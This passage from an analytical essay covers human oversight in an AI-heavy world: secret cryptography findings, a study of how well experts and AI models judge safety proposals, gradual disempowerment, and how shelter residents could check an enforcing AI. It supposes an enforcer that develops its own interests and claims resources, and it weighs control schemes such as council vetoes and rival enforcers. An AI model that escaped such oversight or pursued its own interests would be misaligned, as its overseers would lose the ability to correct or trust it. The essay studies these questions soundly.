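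Access turned out to be the weakest point in December 2026. AI companies had also told the US government about other discoveries, which they did not publish. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote officials as saying that these affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that no official statement named an algorithm, and understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Others had to guess, including Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library and tried to infer the secret from which methods the National Security Agency (NSA) had told its contractors to remove. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. Valsorda probably had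 the expertise to judge the discoveries but wasn't allowed to see them, and a selectively connected community could easily be in the same position.

The last requirement, authority, was spread among several bodies. CIRG could only recommend. NIST can withdraw a standard, and the NSA can instruct the owners of classified systems. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of web traffic, had planned to complete the change by 2029 and moved its deadline up to 2027. These bodies also need staff to use their authority, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency's progress on encryption had come "in spite of the loss" of people.

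### When no proof checker can help

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to check. Most of what a community would want to judge, such as a plan for schools or for AI safety, has no proof and may not show results for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts and AI models judge such plans.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and could then revise their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair.

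The researchers agreed 53 percent of the time before discussion, little better than chance, and 49 percent of the time afterwards. Agreement clearly beat chance, at 68 percent, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree on these pairs 77 percent of the time. A stricter measure, which counts only pairs where a single other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the 92.

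The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 percent of the pairs in August 2026, and almost all the others were close to chance. This was partly because models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it had been written for, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap with an older model, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's rankings of scientific proposals had a correlation of 0.42 with those of a human panel, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. If there were no ties, GPT-4.1 would have put about 71 percent of pairs in the panel's order, compared with 78 percent for a person.

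A model that judged research better than the experts would also get a low score, because the score measures agreement with them. The experts had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out enough of the proposals to show who judged them well. Go players, by contrast, could learn from a program's strange moves because they soon saw who won each game.

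AI does much better where success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery, that already had public tests. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. A community that relied on AI for research could therefore expect rapid progress on whatever it had learned to measure. Its people would still have to choose what was worth measuring, and in *TASTE* even specialists often disagreed about such choices.

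### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if people can judge discoveries well, their judgement is useless if nobody has to listen to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence a government by voting and protesting, but also by paying its taxes and staffing its offices. A state that depends on its citizens' work has good reason to keep them healthy and educated, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems take over the work, elections may continue for some time, but a government loses less by ignoring the results.

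This can happen without any AI seizing power. A firm that replaces its staff with AI may only be keeping up with a rival that did so last year. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. If most income comes from machines, their owners can spend more on persuading governments, and AI-written media can shape what voters want.

One weakness of the argument is that being needed has often not protected workers. The operators of the Sado silver mine depended on their labourers and treated them like slaves. Another is that many societies look after people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners once worked and have children who still do, so we have not yet seen how a society treats a whole population it could replace. Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil.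 That suggests people should secure their rights while institutions still need them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that the danger largely disappears if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. His objection is strong for people who own such a system and some wealth. It is weaker if these systems cost more than ruthless ones, or if their users can't tell good advice from bad. People in an AI-free shelter would have no AI system to advise them.

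Published accounts also differ on whether people would lose understanding or power first. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could see quite clearly what was happening and still have nothing to bargain with. Acemoglu and colleagues' knowledge-collapse model implies the opposite order, with doctors staying in charge of their patients while their profession learns less and less medicine. Both orders occur in practice. Cryptographers in December 2026 had the understanding but not the access. Britain's Ministry of Defence had full authority over its submarine programme but too few people at the shipyard to see how badly the work was going.

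Whether a community loses understanding or power first affects what it should do. If understanding fades first, the community can require some people to keep practising. If power goes first, better education won't bring it back, and the community needs legal rights or something to trade. Each loss also makes the other more likely, because people with no say have little reason to study a system, and people who don't understand it tend to leave decisions to those who do.

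Inside a sealed shelter, the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would mostly keep working, because courts and farms would still need residents to run them. This is one of the best arguments for a shelter. The weak point is the residents' relationship with whatever guards the shelter. Institutions outside a supplied shelter would need nothing from its residents, so deliveries would depend on goodwill or law. Residents of a sealed shelter would depend on its enforcing AI, which wouldn't need them either.

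### Who judges the enforcer?

kh's enforcing AI would probably have to stay ahead of the residents forever, and the ban stops them from catching up. To tell whether the enforcer still works as intended, they would need to understand advanced AI, and people learn that mostly by building it, which is what the enforcer exists to prevent. The first settlers might include engineers who had worked on similar systems. Their great-grandchildren would know those systems only from books, if the ban allowed the books.

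Residents could judge the enforcer by its record instead, but a good enforcer might rarely have to act. Suppose it makes one major decision every ten years. If it got a quarter of them wrong on average, it would still have about a 6 percent chance of making no mistakes in its first century ($0.75^{10}$). To rule out an error rate of 1 percent with similar confidence, residents would need to see nearly 300 correct decisions in a row, which would take almost 3,000 years. They would also have to recognise wrong decisions, and many decisions would concern fine points, such as whether a brain implant counts as AI.

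*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* considers the objection that the enforcers might develop other interests and claim most of the galaxy's resources. kh answers that anyone who fears this should not have trusted a self-improving AI. That is a fair answer to people who do trust one, but it gives the settlers no way to check whether the trust was justified.

One remedy is joint control, in which the enforcer may act only if a human council agrees. This would protect residents from an enforcer that went too far. But if the council can block any action, a faction that wanted AI could win control of the council and block enforcement of the ban. A compromise would let the council veto punishments but not the destruction of a forbidden machine. The council would still have to decide whether a machine was forbidden, with less knowledge than the enforcer it was checking.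 CIRG's advice to combine systems with different foundations might help. If several enforcers of different designs had to explain their decisions separately, a disagreement would at least alert people to a mistake they couldn't have found themselves.

kh also suggests limiting the ban to 100 or 1,000 years, which would leave people free to let AI into their lives after much more thought. A rule is also easier to write if it only has to make sense for that long. A limited term has the further advantage of forcing a decision while residents may still have the records and institutions to make it. Those voting after a century would know less about AI than anyone who had voted at the start, however, and an enforcer that was still more capable than they were would have to step down when told to. The organisers could at least test this early, by having the enforcer hand over control for a trial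 period while some of the engineers who built it were alive.

The third option is to appoint trustees outside the shelter who work with current AI and could inspect the enforcer regularly. They would be the only reviewers able to keep all four things that the lattice review needed. But their visits would break the seal, and they could never reach a galaxy hidden by the expansion of the universe, so this works only for a shelter on Earth or nearby. Trustees would also need a reason to keep caring about people who could offer them nothing. The outsiders who defended Amish schooling in court needed nothing from the Amish, but they lived in the same country and worried about religious freedom for everyone. Their court defense also took only a few years, whereas the trustees would have to find successors for as long as the ban lasted, and those successors might depend on AI to understand what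 they were inspecting.
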